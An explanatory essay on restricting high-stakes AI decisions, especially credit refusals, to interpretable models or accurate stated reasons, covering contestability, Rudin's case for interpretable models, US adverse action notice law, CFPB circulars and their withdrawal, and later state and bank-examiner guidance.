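# Restricting High-Stakes AI to Legible Grounds So That Decisions Can Be Contested

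## The proposal and the terms needed to discuss it

Banks, courts, employers and hospitals increasingly use machine learning, software that finds patterns in past cases, to make or guide decisions about individual people. Some of the resulting models would fit on an index card. Others combine so many factors in so many ways that nobody, including the people who built them, can follow how they reached a given answer. A current debate in AI policy is whether institutions should keep such opaque models out of decisions about loans, liberty, jobs and medical treatment, even where they predict better. One proposal would restrict high-stakes AI to legible grounds, meaning the factors and the rule that actually produced a decision, in a form that the affected person or a reviewer can follow. People could then dispute an AI system's decisions about them.

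Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe Aisha, who applies for a mortgage on her first house. The bank's automated system turns her down because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. But the ratio may be wrong because a clerk mistyped something, the bank used the wrong formula, or its figures are out of date.

To show that the refusal was a mistake, Aisha needs to know at least that the ratio counted against her and what figure the bank has on file. If the bank has 48 percent on file and she calculates 31 percent from her payslips and statements, she has good grounds for asking someone to look again. To get the refusal reversed, she also needs to show that the same system would have approved her at 31 percent. She can work that out herself if she has the rule. Otherwise, someone at the bank has to run the corrected figure through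 the system.

### A strict form and a weaker one

In its strict form, the proposal allows only interpretable models, which are simple enough that their own workings serve as the explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for them in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She suggests a milder mandate there, which would bar an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. The strict form would also bar opaque models that perform better, and so give up some performance.

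The weaker form allows any model, however complex, so long as the institution can state the true reasons for each decision. US credit law is already close to this. A lender has to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that using a complex model does not excuse a lender from giving them. The difficulty is in defining "true". Rudin complains that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation leaves unclear whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model behind it.

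### Contestability, recourse and justification

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes for which people ask for explanations. One is contestability, a person's ability to show that a past decision about her was wrong and to get the institution to review or reverse it. They describe it as having enough information to use as a basis for demanding that the institution revoke the decision. By "revoke" they can mean a review, a correction or a fresh run of the procedure.

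Recourse is a person's ability to change her circumstances so that a future decision is in her favor. For example, a bank offers recourse when it tells an applicant to pay off $4,000 of card debt and apply again. This assumes that the refusal was right and that the bank and the applicant have roughly the same interests. Telling Aisha to pay down a debt she doesn't have is worse than useless. Contesting a decision, by contrast, is adversarial, because a bank that admits an error may lose trust or face a claim.

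Justification concerns whether the model as a whole is reliable, fair and lawful enough to use on all applicants. Experts settle that by testing, and the developer and the institution bear the burden of proof. When someone contests a decision, the burden shifts to that person. A model that is right 95 times in 100 may be well justified and still be wrong about Aisha.

Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, under which the information a person brings against a decision must be enough to start a review, from an overturn standard, under which it must be enough to reverse the decision. They include only the triggering standard in their definition. This choice affects how one reads the evidence on whether explanations work, because a reason that is enough to have a loan application reviewed again may fall well short of what is needed to have it approved.

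To explain what makes a refusal wrong, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, start from the lender's own aims. Ideally, the lender would approve exactly the applicants who would repay (*y* = 1), but nobody knows *y* in advance. So the lender picks a cutoff *τ* and means to approve anyone whose chance of repaying, given the facts *x* about her, is above it (*p(x)* > *τ*). The lender doesn't know *p* either. It has a model's estimate of it, *p̂*, and a file of recorded facts, *x̃*, which may contain mistakes. Aisha's actual decision depends on whether *p̂(x̃)* > *τ*.

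A refusal can therefore be wrong in two ways. The applicant would have repaid, or her true facts put her above the lender's cutoff but an error in the model or her file led to the refusal. Both count as wrongful refusals here. The first kind reflects less badly on the lender, because even a lender that applied its cutoff flawlessly would refuse some people who would have repaid, a risk it accepted when it chose *τ*.

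Freiesleben and colleagues then name three kinds of evidence that ought to make a lender reconsider if it takes its own standards seriously. A recorded fact may be false, as with Aisha's ratio. The model may leave out something important about her. Or other, equally good models may give different answers about her. On most data, many different models predict about equally well (together they are called the Rashomon set), and the lender's choice among them is partly arbitrary. If 30 out of 100 such models would approve Aisha and 70 would refuse her, a model drawn at random from the set has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her, whichever answer is correct.

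None of these is a readable account of how the model works, which is a difficulty for the proposal. But an interpretable model makes one of them much easier to use. With a published points table, Aisha could enter the correct ratio and add up her own score.

She would also have to suspect that something had gone wrong. France's Defender of Rights, in *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), reports few complaints about automated decisions by public bodies. It found that complainants mostly object to the outcome, because they cannot directly see the process that led to it.

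### Models that people can read, and models that they cannot

People have drawn up scorecards by hand since at least 1928. Each fact about a person adds or subtracts a few points, and the total corresponds to a level of risk. Rudin reproduces one that an algorithm built from data to estimate the risk that someone is arrested within three years of release. Four facts add a point each, among them having at least two prior arrests and being 18 to 24 on release. Being 40 or older subtracts a point. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and nothing else on the list scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1 percent. A 41-year-old with the same record scores 0, or 26.9 percent. Anyone can check the sum and object to how much of it comes from age.

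A rule list is a series of if-then statements in which the first one that fits a person determines the prediction. Rudin gives an example learned from Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

Additive models replace the points with curves. The score is a sum, *β₀ + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + …*, with one curve per factor, so a reader can look up what an income of $40,000 contributed, whatever the other factors were. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves by cycling through the factors one at a time. At each step it fits a very small decision tree to one factor to reduce the remaining error, and it repeats the cycle up to ten thousand times. It can also include a few terms for pairs of factors.

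A readable model can still learn patterns that don't make sense. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, trained models on loans from the peer-to-peer platform Lending Club and found that one pair of features, salary and loan size, produced a pattern that looked backwards. People with higher salaries who wanted smaller loans were rated more likely to default than people with lower salaries who wanted bigger ones. Because the pattern was visible, the researchers could spot it and test how little accuracy they would lose by leaving such pairs out.

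Among opaque models, boosted trees are the standard choice for data in rows and columns. Like an EBM, XGBoost, the version that Schwartz and colleagues used as their benchmark, adds up many small trees, but a single tree can combine several factors, so the total no longer splits into one curve for each factor. Neural networks pass their inputs through layers of simple calculations with vast numbers of adjustable parameters, and the Defender of Rights warns in its report that even their designers "lose the ability to understand the logic behind the results produced". Language models are very large neural networks trained on text. One of them could process a whole loan application and write a fluent reason for refusing it, but that reason would be more output, not a record of the computation.

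Secrecy can also make a model opaque. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes in more than 130 factors, and its owner does not publish the formula. Based on the tool's documentation, Rudin thinks COMPAS would count as interpretable if the company released the formula. Publication would fix that kind of opacity, but publishing a neural network's parameters would not help Aisha.

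A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's decision, produced afterwards by a separate method. Some explanations estimate how much each factor contributed, as the widely used methods LIME and SHAP do. Others are counterfactuals, which name a change that would have reversed the result ("with $5,000 more income you would have qualified").

### What "more accurate" means

Nearly all of these models can produce a score, and a lender has to choose a cutoff. Any cutoff risks two kinds of error, refusing people who would have repaid and lending to people who default. Moving the cutoff reduces one and increases the other. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, illustrates this with a lender that makes $300 on each loan repaid and loses $700 on each default. The table applies those dollar amounts to an invented example with one model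 and 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would not.

| Cutoff | Wrongful refusals | Loans that default | Correct decisions | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 | 50 | 55% | $85,000 |
| Middle | 160 | 110 | 73% | $115,000 |
| Lenient | 40 | 160 | 80% | $116,000 |
| None (approve everyone) | 0 | 200 | 80% | $100,000 |

Moving from the middle cutoff to the lenient one reduces wrongful rejections from 160 to 40 but hardly changes the lender's profit, so a lender could pick either without much thought. The model is the same in every row, so people who debate only which model to use can miss a large part of what happens to applicants.

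The percentage of correct decisions is also a poor guide. Approving everyone without a model gets 80 percent of decisions right, the same as the lenient cutoff. For this reason *STRIKE* (2026), a paper on predicting credit default, uses the area under the curve (AUC) as its main measure, as do many others in the field.

AUC is the chance that a model gives a better score to a randomly chosen applicant who would repay than to a randomly chosen applicant who would default. Google's teaching page *Classification* explains that 0.5 is coin-flipping and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The invented model in the table has an AUC of about 0.67. Predicting who will repay is hard, and this is close to what Schwartz and colleagues got on the Lending Club loans, about a fifth of which defaulted.

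AUC averages over every possible cutoff, so it can hide how a model performs at the one a lender uses, as *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) points out. One can easily construct a second model with the same AUC of 0.67 that, for the same 160 defaults, wrongly refuses 72 people where the model in the table refuses 40. The second model makes up for this at the strict end. AUC also depends on the mix of cases. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a fertility-treatment model whose reported AUC was too high because the test sample contained many obvious cases. An interpretable model's accuracy loss is the performance lost by using it in place of the best available opaque one. Studies usually report this loss as a gap in AUC, which does not convert directly into a number of wrongful refusals.

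### Three positions and four questions of fact

Rudin and her supporters want interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and they mostly deny that this sacrifices much accuracy. A middle position would let institutions use complex models and explain the decisions afterwards, provided the explanations are true to the model. A third camp puts accuracy first. Huang and Grote cite several critics of a right to explanation. Some of these critics would have independent bodies certify models as safe, as regulators do with medicines, rather than ask each patient or borrower to inspect the reasoning.

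*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) includes a hypothetical that shows how far apart these positions can be. It compares a diagnostic tool that errs 2 percent of the time and explains nothing with a physician who errs 15 percent of the time and can explain everything. Ramachandram and colleagues expect most people to hesitate to use the tool. Someone who puts accuracy first would answer that using the physician instead means 13 more wrong diagnoses in every hundred.

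Part of this disagreement is about values, which no experiment will settle, but much of it depends on facts. One is how much accuracy interpretable models give up. If they give up almost none, the strict form sacrifices little and the hypothetical about the physician is irrelevant. Another is whether anyone can trust the reasons an institution gives for an opaque model's decision. If not, the middle position is hard to defend, because it depends on people getting the true reasons and they would get only plausible ones. It also matters whether readable reasons help people overturn wrong decisions in practice. If they don't, the strict form would reduce accuracy without helping Aisha. Finally, the loss of accuracy may grow as opaque models improve, in which case a restriction that is acceptable today might not stay so.

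## US law on reasons for refusing credit, and the CFPB's 2022 position

For almost fifty years, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons when they refuse people credit. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In March 1976 it extended the ban to race, color, religion, national origin and age, among other things, and gave rejected applicants a right to a statement of reasons. Subsection (d) of the U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* subchapter contains that right and requires the reasons to be specific.

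The detailed rules are in Regulation B. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, transferred responsibility for the regulation from the Federal Reserve to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in July 2011, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). Section 1002.9 covers the adverse action notice, which a lender must send when it refuses credit or worsens its terms. The CFPB's official commentary on that section, *Comment for 1002.9*, explains how the section applies in particular cases.

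### What Congress and the courts wanted from the notice

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a policy statement on complex models, describes the purposes of the rule. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a federal appeals court named two goals, consumer protection and education. The court expected the notice to protect consumers because lenders who know they will have to explain a decision are less likely to discriminate. Another appeals court repeated the argument in *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004). The requirement could deter discrimination even if no applicant read the notices, though presumably only if lenders thought somebody might catch a false reason.

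The educational purpose is broad. According to a 1976 Senate report, people who know why a lender refused them can work on their credit, and if the lender relied on wrong or incomplete information, they can get the mistake fixed. Congress therefore expected one short notice to serve both recourse (working on one's credit) and contestability (getting a mistake fixed). It also thought the notices would help competition among lenders.

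The reasons for refusing credit that Congress had in mind were fairly concrete. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* opens with a passage from the legislative history that gives as examples a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and too much existing debt.

### When a lender owes a notice

A lender takes adverse action when it refuses or revokes credit, changes the terms of an existing arrangement for the worse, or declines to lend in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested. Adverse action does not include refusing more credit to a borrower who is already behind on payments or who would go over an agreed limit.

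Even an informal inquiry can lead to a notice. If someone asks a bank whether she would get a mortgage, and the bank looks at her record and tells her it would refuse because of a bankruptcy, then according to the CFPB's comments the bank has denied an application, whatever it calls the conversation.

A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it can either include the reasons in writing or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. If it does the latter, she has 60 days to ask, and the lender has another 30 days to reply. If she doesn't ask, the lender has complied without ever giving her the reasons. Lenders that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year can do all of this orally.

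### What counts as a reason

Under Regulation B, a lender's reasons for refusing credit must be specific and include the principal ones, meaning the factors that mattered most. A lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or that her score was too low, which is the answer an automated system most easily produces.

The reasons must also be the real ones. If the lender used a scoring system, it may list only factors that the system actually scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Under the comments, for example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. A lender also can't cite missing paperwork as the reason if it had enough information to decide without it.

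The comments also cover the many lenders that combine a model with human judgment. If the model rejects an applicant, the reasons must come from the factors in the model. If the model passes her but a loan officer turns her down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. Some systems also have a gray band of scores that lead to neither approval nor refusal. If an officer refuses someone in that band, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review. A bank therefore can't avoid giving the model's reasons by having a person sign off on the refusal.

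These requirements have two important limits. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but according to the comments, giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender also doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" even though "too short a period of residence" would be more informative.

Allowing lenders to name a factor without saying in which direction it counted against the applicant requires less than Congress described in 1976, when the example was *short* residence. The omission hardly matters for residence, because anyone can guess the direction. With a machine-learned model, the guess may be wrong. Schwartz and colleagues found a pattern in their loan data in which people with higher salaries who wanted smaller loans came out as riskier. An applicant refused because of that pattern, who received an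 accurate notice listing "income" and "loan amount", would naturally but wrongly conclude that she earned too little and had asked for too much.

### Working out the reasons from a scorecard

The comments don't require lenders to use any particular method for choosing the principal reasons, but they describe two that would comply. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and the reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One method uses the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

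An invented scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 100. One factor is credit utilization, the share of available credit that a borrower is already using. Lower utilization earns more points.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| Credit utilization | 35 | 32 | +3 |
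| Total | 85 | 102 | −17 |

The applicant has 85 points, so the lender refuses her. Under the near-the-pass-mark method, the notice should list payment history and then length of credit history. It can't list utilization, because she did better on it than the people who narrowly passed. Length of credit history comes second, even though it is her lowest score at 20 points, because nearly everyone near the pass mark scores low on it and she is only 5 points behind them.

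Whether length of history belongs on the list is debatable, because an average length of history for the group would have brought her score only to 90, short of the 100 she needed. An average payment history would have brought her to exactly 100. But the comments don't specify how large a shortfall makes a reason a principal one, and leaving out a principal reason is a violation, so a careful lender would list both.

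The other method can give a different result. Suppose this lender gets many applications from young people with short credit histories and small balances, and the averages among all applicants are 40 for payment history, 18 for length of history and 38 for utilization. Compared with these averages, our applicant is 10 points behind on payment history, 3 points behind on utilization and 2 points ahead on length of history, so her notice would list payment history and utilization.

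Both notices comply with the regulation, although only one gives her reason to worry about her card balances. Everyone can see the model's points and add them up, but the lender still has to choose whom to compare her with before it can name her reasons. So a demand for "the true reasons" is a bit underspecified even for the simplest models.

Whichever notice she gets will be two lines long. The lender doesn't have to tell her the pass mark, how many points she got for each factor, or that a better payment history would have been enough by itself. Someone with the scorecard could work out all of that, which suggests that the strict form of the proposal would give applicants much more than current law does.

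The arithmetic carries over easily to other additive models. In an EBM, for instance, the height of each factor's curve at the applicant's value can be used in place of points. Terms for pairs of factors complicate this, because the lender has to decide which of the two factors to assign them to. The arithmetic does not carry over to boosted trees or neural networks, which don't give each factor its own points, so a lender that uses one of them has to estimate each factor's contribution by some other method, such as SHAP. The comments, evidently written with scorecards in mind, allow any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two they describe, but it is hard to see how a lender could check this for a model on which neither of the two will run.

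### Separate duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a decision relies on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file on a person's debts and payments. ECOA's notice rules apply only to creditors, but the FCRA's apply to anyone who takes adverse action because of something in a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers, as the CFPB noted in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). The FCRA is therefore the closest US federal law comes to a general duty of this kind outside lending, though it depends on where the information came from, not on how complex the model is.

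If a credit score contributed to the decision, the notice must include the score. The Federal Reserve Board (2011) listed the other contents when it updated the rules: the range of possible scores, the date of the score, who provided it, and up to four key factors that hurt it. The notice can list a fifth if the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit was among them. The applicant can also get a free copy of her report and dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it.

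The key factors explain why a person's credit score was low, whereas the principal reasons under ECOA explain why the lender refused her. A lender might refuse a borrower with an excellent score because she has just changed jobs. According to the CFPB's comments, a lender does not satisfy ECOA by listing the key factors or by telling the applicant that it looked at her credit report. If overdue debts in the report led to the refusal, the lender has to mention them in the notice.

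Aisha's options depend on why her debt-to-income ratio is wrong. If a credit bureau lists a car loan she never took out, she can get her report for free, find the loan and dispute it. If a clerk at the bank mistyped her salary, the error isn't in any consumer report. ECOA then entitles her to learn that the ratio was a principal reason for the refusal. To contest it, she also needs to know that the bank has 48 percent on file, but federal law doesn't require the bank to tell her.

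Congress did give mortgage applicants a right to see one underlying figure, the home's estimated value. A lender must give them a copy of every appraisal or other valuation, including a computer's estimate, whether or not it approves the loan. Aisha could therefore check the bank's figure for the value of the house, but she has no similar right to check its figure for her income.

### The 2022 circular on complex models

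Some lenders were using algorithms so complex that the lenders could not accurately identify their own reasons for refusing credit. In May 2022 the CFPB considered whether these lenders still had to give specific reasons.

In 2022, the CFPB said that the duty to give reasons applies to every credit decision, regardless of the technology used, and that the reasons must be specific and accurate. A lender therefore may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving such reasons. In the CFPB's view, a lender's failure to understand its own methods is "not a cognizable defense", meaning that a court should not accept it as an excuse.

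The CFPB's circular restricts what lenders may do with a model and does not single out any type of model. Two banks could use the same neural network, and only the one that could work out its true reasons for refusing credit would be within the law. This is the weaker form of restriction in the debate about legible grounds. But the circular has no exception for models that predict better, so a lender couldn't defend an unexplainable model by showing that it approved more good borrowers.

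In a footnote, the CFPB said that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". It did not forbid lenders to use methods such as SHAP or LIME, but it did not accept a plausible list of factors from them as sufficient. The CFPB was clear that an explanation has to be accurate, which is the point Rudin complains about in EU law.

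The CFPB was much less clear about what validation involves. With a scorecard, a lender checks the reasons by subtraction. With an opaque model, it might change the factors named in the notice and see whether the model's output changes, or compare the lists that several explanation methods produce. But a lender could do either and still not know whether it had found the *principal* reasons, and the CFPB did not propose a test or a pass mark. Researchers have tested post-hoc methods on models whose workings they already knew. Those results, discussed later, bear directly on how much of an obstacle the footnote was.

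In the meantime the footnote gave lenders a practical incentive to use interpretable models. A bank could comply by doing arithmetic if its model was interpretable, but with an opaque model it took on an open-ended duty to prove that its explanations were right. If the difference in accuracy was small, a cautious compliance department would probably have preferred the interpretable model without being ordered to.

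### The 2023 circular on checklists

The regulation includes sample forms that list common reasons for refusal, and lenders tick the ones that apply. In September 2023 the CFPB issued Circular 2023-03 to deal with lenders whose models used factors not on the list. The CFPB said that ticking the closest item is a violation if that item wasn't the actual reason. Lenders have to change the form, or tick "other" and write in the actual reason.

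The CFPB also objected to reasons that are true but vague. In its example, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession. The lender might treat this as a prediction about her future earnings and write "insufficient projected income" on the notice. The CFPB thought this would probably break the law, because the factor in the model was her profession, which the notice doesn't mention.

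The difference affects how an applicant can contest the decision. An applicant who reads "insufficient projected income" will send in payslips, which the model may never have used. One who reads "profession" can tell the lender if it has the wrong job on file. She can also object that judging people by their profession is unfair, which she could not have done with the vaguer reason.

The CFPB treated existing accounts the same way. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, citing "purchasing history" as the reason is probably not enough. The notice would have to give details such as the type of store, its location or what she bought. The practice predates modern AI. The CFPB pointed to a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited people's credit partly because they used their cards at places like pawn shops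 and night clubs.

Giving specific reasons for a refusal gets harder as a model uses more factors. A model with ten factors can have four principal reasons, but if a model uses two thousand, the four largest may account for only a small part of a refusal, and the rest may be hundreds of small details about the applicant's transactions. The lender could report the four and leave most of the decision unexplained, or group the details under a heading like "spending patterns", the kind of vagueness the CFPB warned against. The CFPB did not explain how a lender should choose between these options, and the guideline of about four reasons was never meant for such models.

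### The withdrawal and what it left in place

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, an advisory opinion on notices to people who already have an account with the lender, and dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. Anyone who knew the rule about "black-box" credit models only from the 2022 circular might reasonably think that the rule no longer applied.

The withdrawal of the circulars changed little legally, because they never bound lenders. In the 2023 circular, the CFPB described them as statements of policy that do not "impose any legal requirements" on anyone outside the agency. The statute and the regulation do bind lenders, and the withdrawal changed neither. A lender still owes each rejected applicant specific reasons. These must include the principal reasons and, according to the official comments, describe the factors the lender actually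 considered or scored.

The CFPB's 2022 conclusion follows from these sources alone. The statute has no exception for complicated technology. A lender that can't find out which factors led to a refusal can't describe them accurately, so it can't send a lawful notice. It must either find a way to get the reasons or stop using the model for decisions that require them. The same applies to existing accounts, because the statute counts a change in their terms as adverse action.

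The footnote on post-hoc explanation is a bigger loss, because neither the statute nor section 1002.9 and its comments mention validating an approximation. A lender still needs some basis for believing that its stated reasons are accurate, but it could now argue that running a standard method like SHAP is enough, and no federal document in force plainly contradicts that argument. Lenders and other enforcers also lost the CFPB's public commitment to its 2022 reading of the law, so they have less idea what to expect.

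### Changes to the regulation in 2026

The CFPB later amended Regulation B through a rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful if it harmed one group more than others, even unintentionally. It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. It also added restrictions on special-purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for groups with poor access to credit. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, criticized all three changes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

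None of the three is about reasons for refusal. The CFPB's page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, mentions no change to adverse action notices in its summary of the rule and still lists them among the topics the regulation covers. On 24 August 2026, a month after the rule took effect, the instructions for the sample forms still told lenders to add any factor missing from the form or explain it under "other". The 2023 circular had relied on this CFPB wording.

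The end of the effects test may make the notices more important. Before the change, someone who suspected a model of bias could point to lopsided refusal rates. The CFPB now takes the view that ECOA does not allow such claims, so a person who believes a lender discriminated has to look for evidence of intent. The lender's stated reasons for refusing her are among the few pieces of evidence she receives without going to court.

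In a second rule, of 1 May 2026, the CFPB cut the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, including their reasons for denial. Businesses that apply for credit still have a right to reasons, but researchers and regulators will not get a database they could have searched for lenders that give the same vague reason thousands of times.

### Bank examiners and their critics

In most of their day-to-day handling of AI, banks respond more to their examiners than to lawsuits. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on 4 November 2026 for examiners reviewing banks' use of AI. The guidance is titled *Super Intelligence* (2026) because a recent executive order uses "super intelligence" as the new name for what earlier law called artificial intelligence. The term does not require the systems to be superhuman.

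The OCC's guidance (2026) covers credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and much else. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and suggests that banks classify each use by the harm a failure could do and the amount of human oversight, rather than by the sophistication of the technology. It points out that a simple rule-based program with permission to move money could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents. People who want interpretable models for high-stakes decisions would agree that the stakes should come first, but would add that a bank can't oversee a model it can't interpret.

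Under the OCC's guidance, explainability is only one of many factors a bank may consider when assessing a use of AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The summary also reports that banks' legal obligations are unchanged and that the OCC recognizes that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. The guidance creates no enforceable requirements. However, banks usually follow such guidance closely, as Schroeder (2026) noted for Reuters in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*.

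Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, said the OCC's AI guidance ignored the risk of models turning down creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Evan LeFlore, who works on AI for the group, asked how a bank that can't explain a denial could call its processes credible. The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

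The complaint is partly fair. ECOA already guarantees reasons to anyone a lender refuses, whether or not AI was involved, so the group is asking for something the law already provides. But nobody checks whether the reasons are true. An applicant can't, because she sees only her own notice and not the model. An examiner could, and the OCC might have told examiners to test a sample of notices against the model that produced the decisions. Independent audits would also provide this check.

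But the November guidance was perhaps the wrong target. The OCC meant it mainly for generative AI, such as language models, and for autonomous AI agents. For other models, including the boosted trees that score loan applications, the OCC refers examiners to the model risk guidance it issued with the Federal Reserve in April. The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. So a bank that scores applicants with XGBoost and a bank that uses a language model to read their applications now fall under different guidance, although both owe the applicant the same notice.

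Two weeks after the OCC's guidance came out, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve raised a different worry, that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending, standing in for something like race that a lender may not use (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). An accurate notice does little about this, because "rental history" might be the true and specific reason for a refusal and an applicant still couldn't tell from it whether the model had in effect picked out her neighborhood or her ethnic group. She would need figures on how the model treats many people, which the effects test formerly gave her a legal way to use.

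Her rights also depend on the source of the rental record. If it came from a company that compiles consumer reports, the lender must name the company and she can dispute the record. If she uploaded the payments herself, she is entitled only to the lender's reasons under ECOA.

### State enforcement and Colorado's new law

State attorneys general and state regulators can also enforce federal consumer financial law, and they have their own statutes. In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over claims that its AI underwriting had disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. A lender that stopped worrying about its models because of the withdrawal would be taking a risk in states like Massachusetts.

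Colorado has gone further than enforcing existing law. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there will have to disclose clearly when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. If AI leads them to deny a loan or a new account, they must show the customer all the data it used and give her a way to correct mistakes. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company can refuse a customer's request for human review.

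This would be a large improvement for Aisha, who wouldn't have to guess from a phrase on a form. In Colorado, the bank would have to show her the 48 percent or the mistyped salary behind it, and she could send in her payslips and have the record corrected. The two laws work better together than either does alone. If the model used two thousand pieces of data, she might have trouble finding the wrong one, but her ECOA notice should tell her roughly where to look.

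Even if she saw the data, she would not know whether the model would have approved her at 31 percent. Unless she also had the rule, she would depend on the bank to rerun her application, and on Colorado's rules about when the bank can refuse human review of the result.

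## The case for using only interpretable models

If Aisha had the rule, she could put in 31 percent and work out the answer herself, without depending on the bank to rerun her application. Cynthia Rudin, a professor of computer science at Duke University, wants lenders, courts and hospitals to use models that allow this. In a paper released as a preprint in 2018 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, she criticizes the explanations that companies attach to opaque models and disputes the belief that these models are accurate enough to justify their opacity.

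### Explanations that differ from the model

The post-hoc explanations Rudin criticizes are simpler models that imitate an opaque one. If the imitation matched the opaque model in every case, a lender could use the imitation instead. So Rudin concludes that such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the opaque model on 90 percent of applicants misdescribes the other 10 percent, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in.

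Even an imitation that makes the same predictions may use different factors. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in US data, an imitation could reproduce many of the predictions from race alone, and a defendant would be told that the model flagged him because he is black. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made roughly this mistake. It fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in its own model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race, though COMPAS may not use race at all. A lender that made the same mistake would send applicants false principal reasons.

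The "must" is a bit too strong, though, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. If the bank reruns Aisha's file at 31 percent and the model approves her, then "we would have approved you at 31 percent" is exactly true, even if nobody understands the model. Rudin's argument still applies to general accounts of how a model behaves, and to reasons a lender derives from them.

### Mistakes that opacity hides

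COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand from a survey. If they get 1 percent of the entries wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 percent of defendants have at least one mistake in their file. With three factors, it would be about 3 percent. A defendant can't tell whether a mistake changed his score, because he doesn't have the formula. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and many judges may not know that they have to account for it themselves.

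Opacity can also hide a bad pattern that the model learned from correct data. In the best-known example, researchers in the 1990s trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send the low-risk ones home. A neural network was the most accurate. But one of the readable models, a set of rules, included one saying that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors tended to put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that followed the model might have sent those patients home.

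The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned. Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to these records in *Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (2015) with an additive model, a close relative of the EBM. The asthma effect appeared again, but as a separate term that anyone could read off a chart and a doctor could set to zero without changing the rest of the model.

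This repair would probably lower the model's score on a standard test. The test patients come from the same hospitals, where people with asthma did survive more often, so a model that ignores the pattern predicts their deaths less accurately. A measured accuracy gap can therefore come partly from patterns that no hospital should act on.

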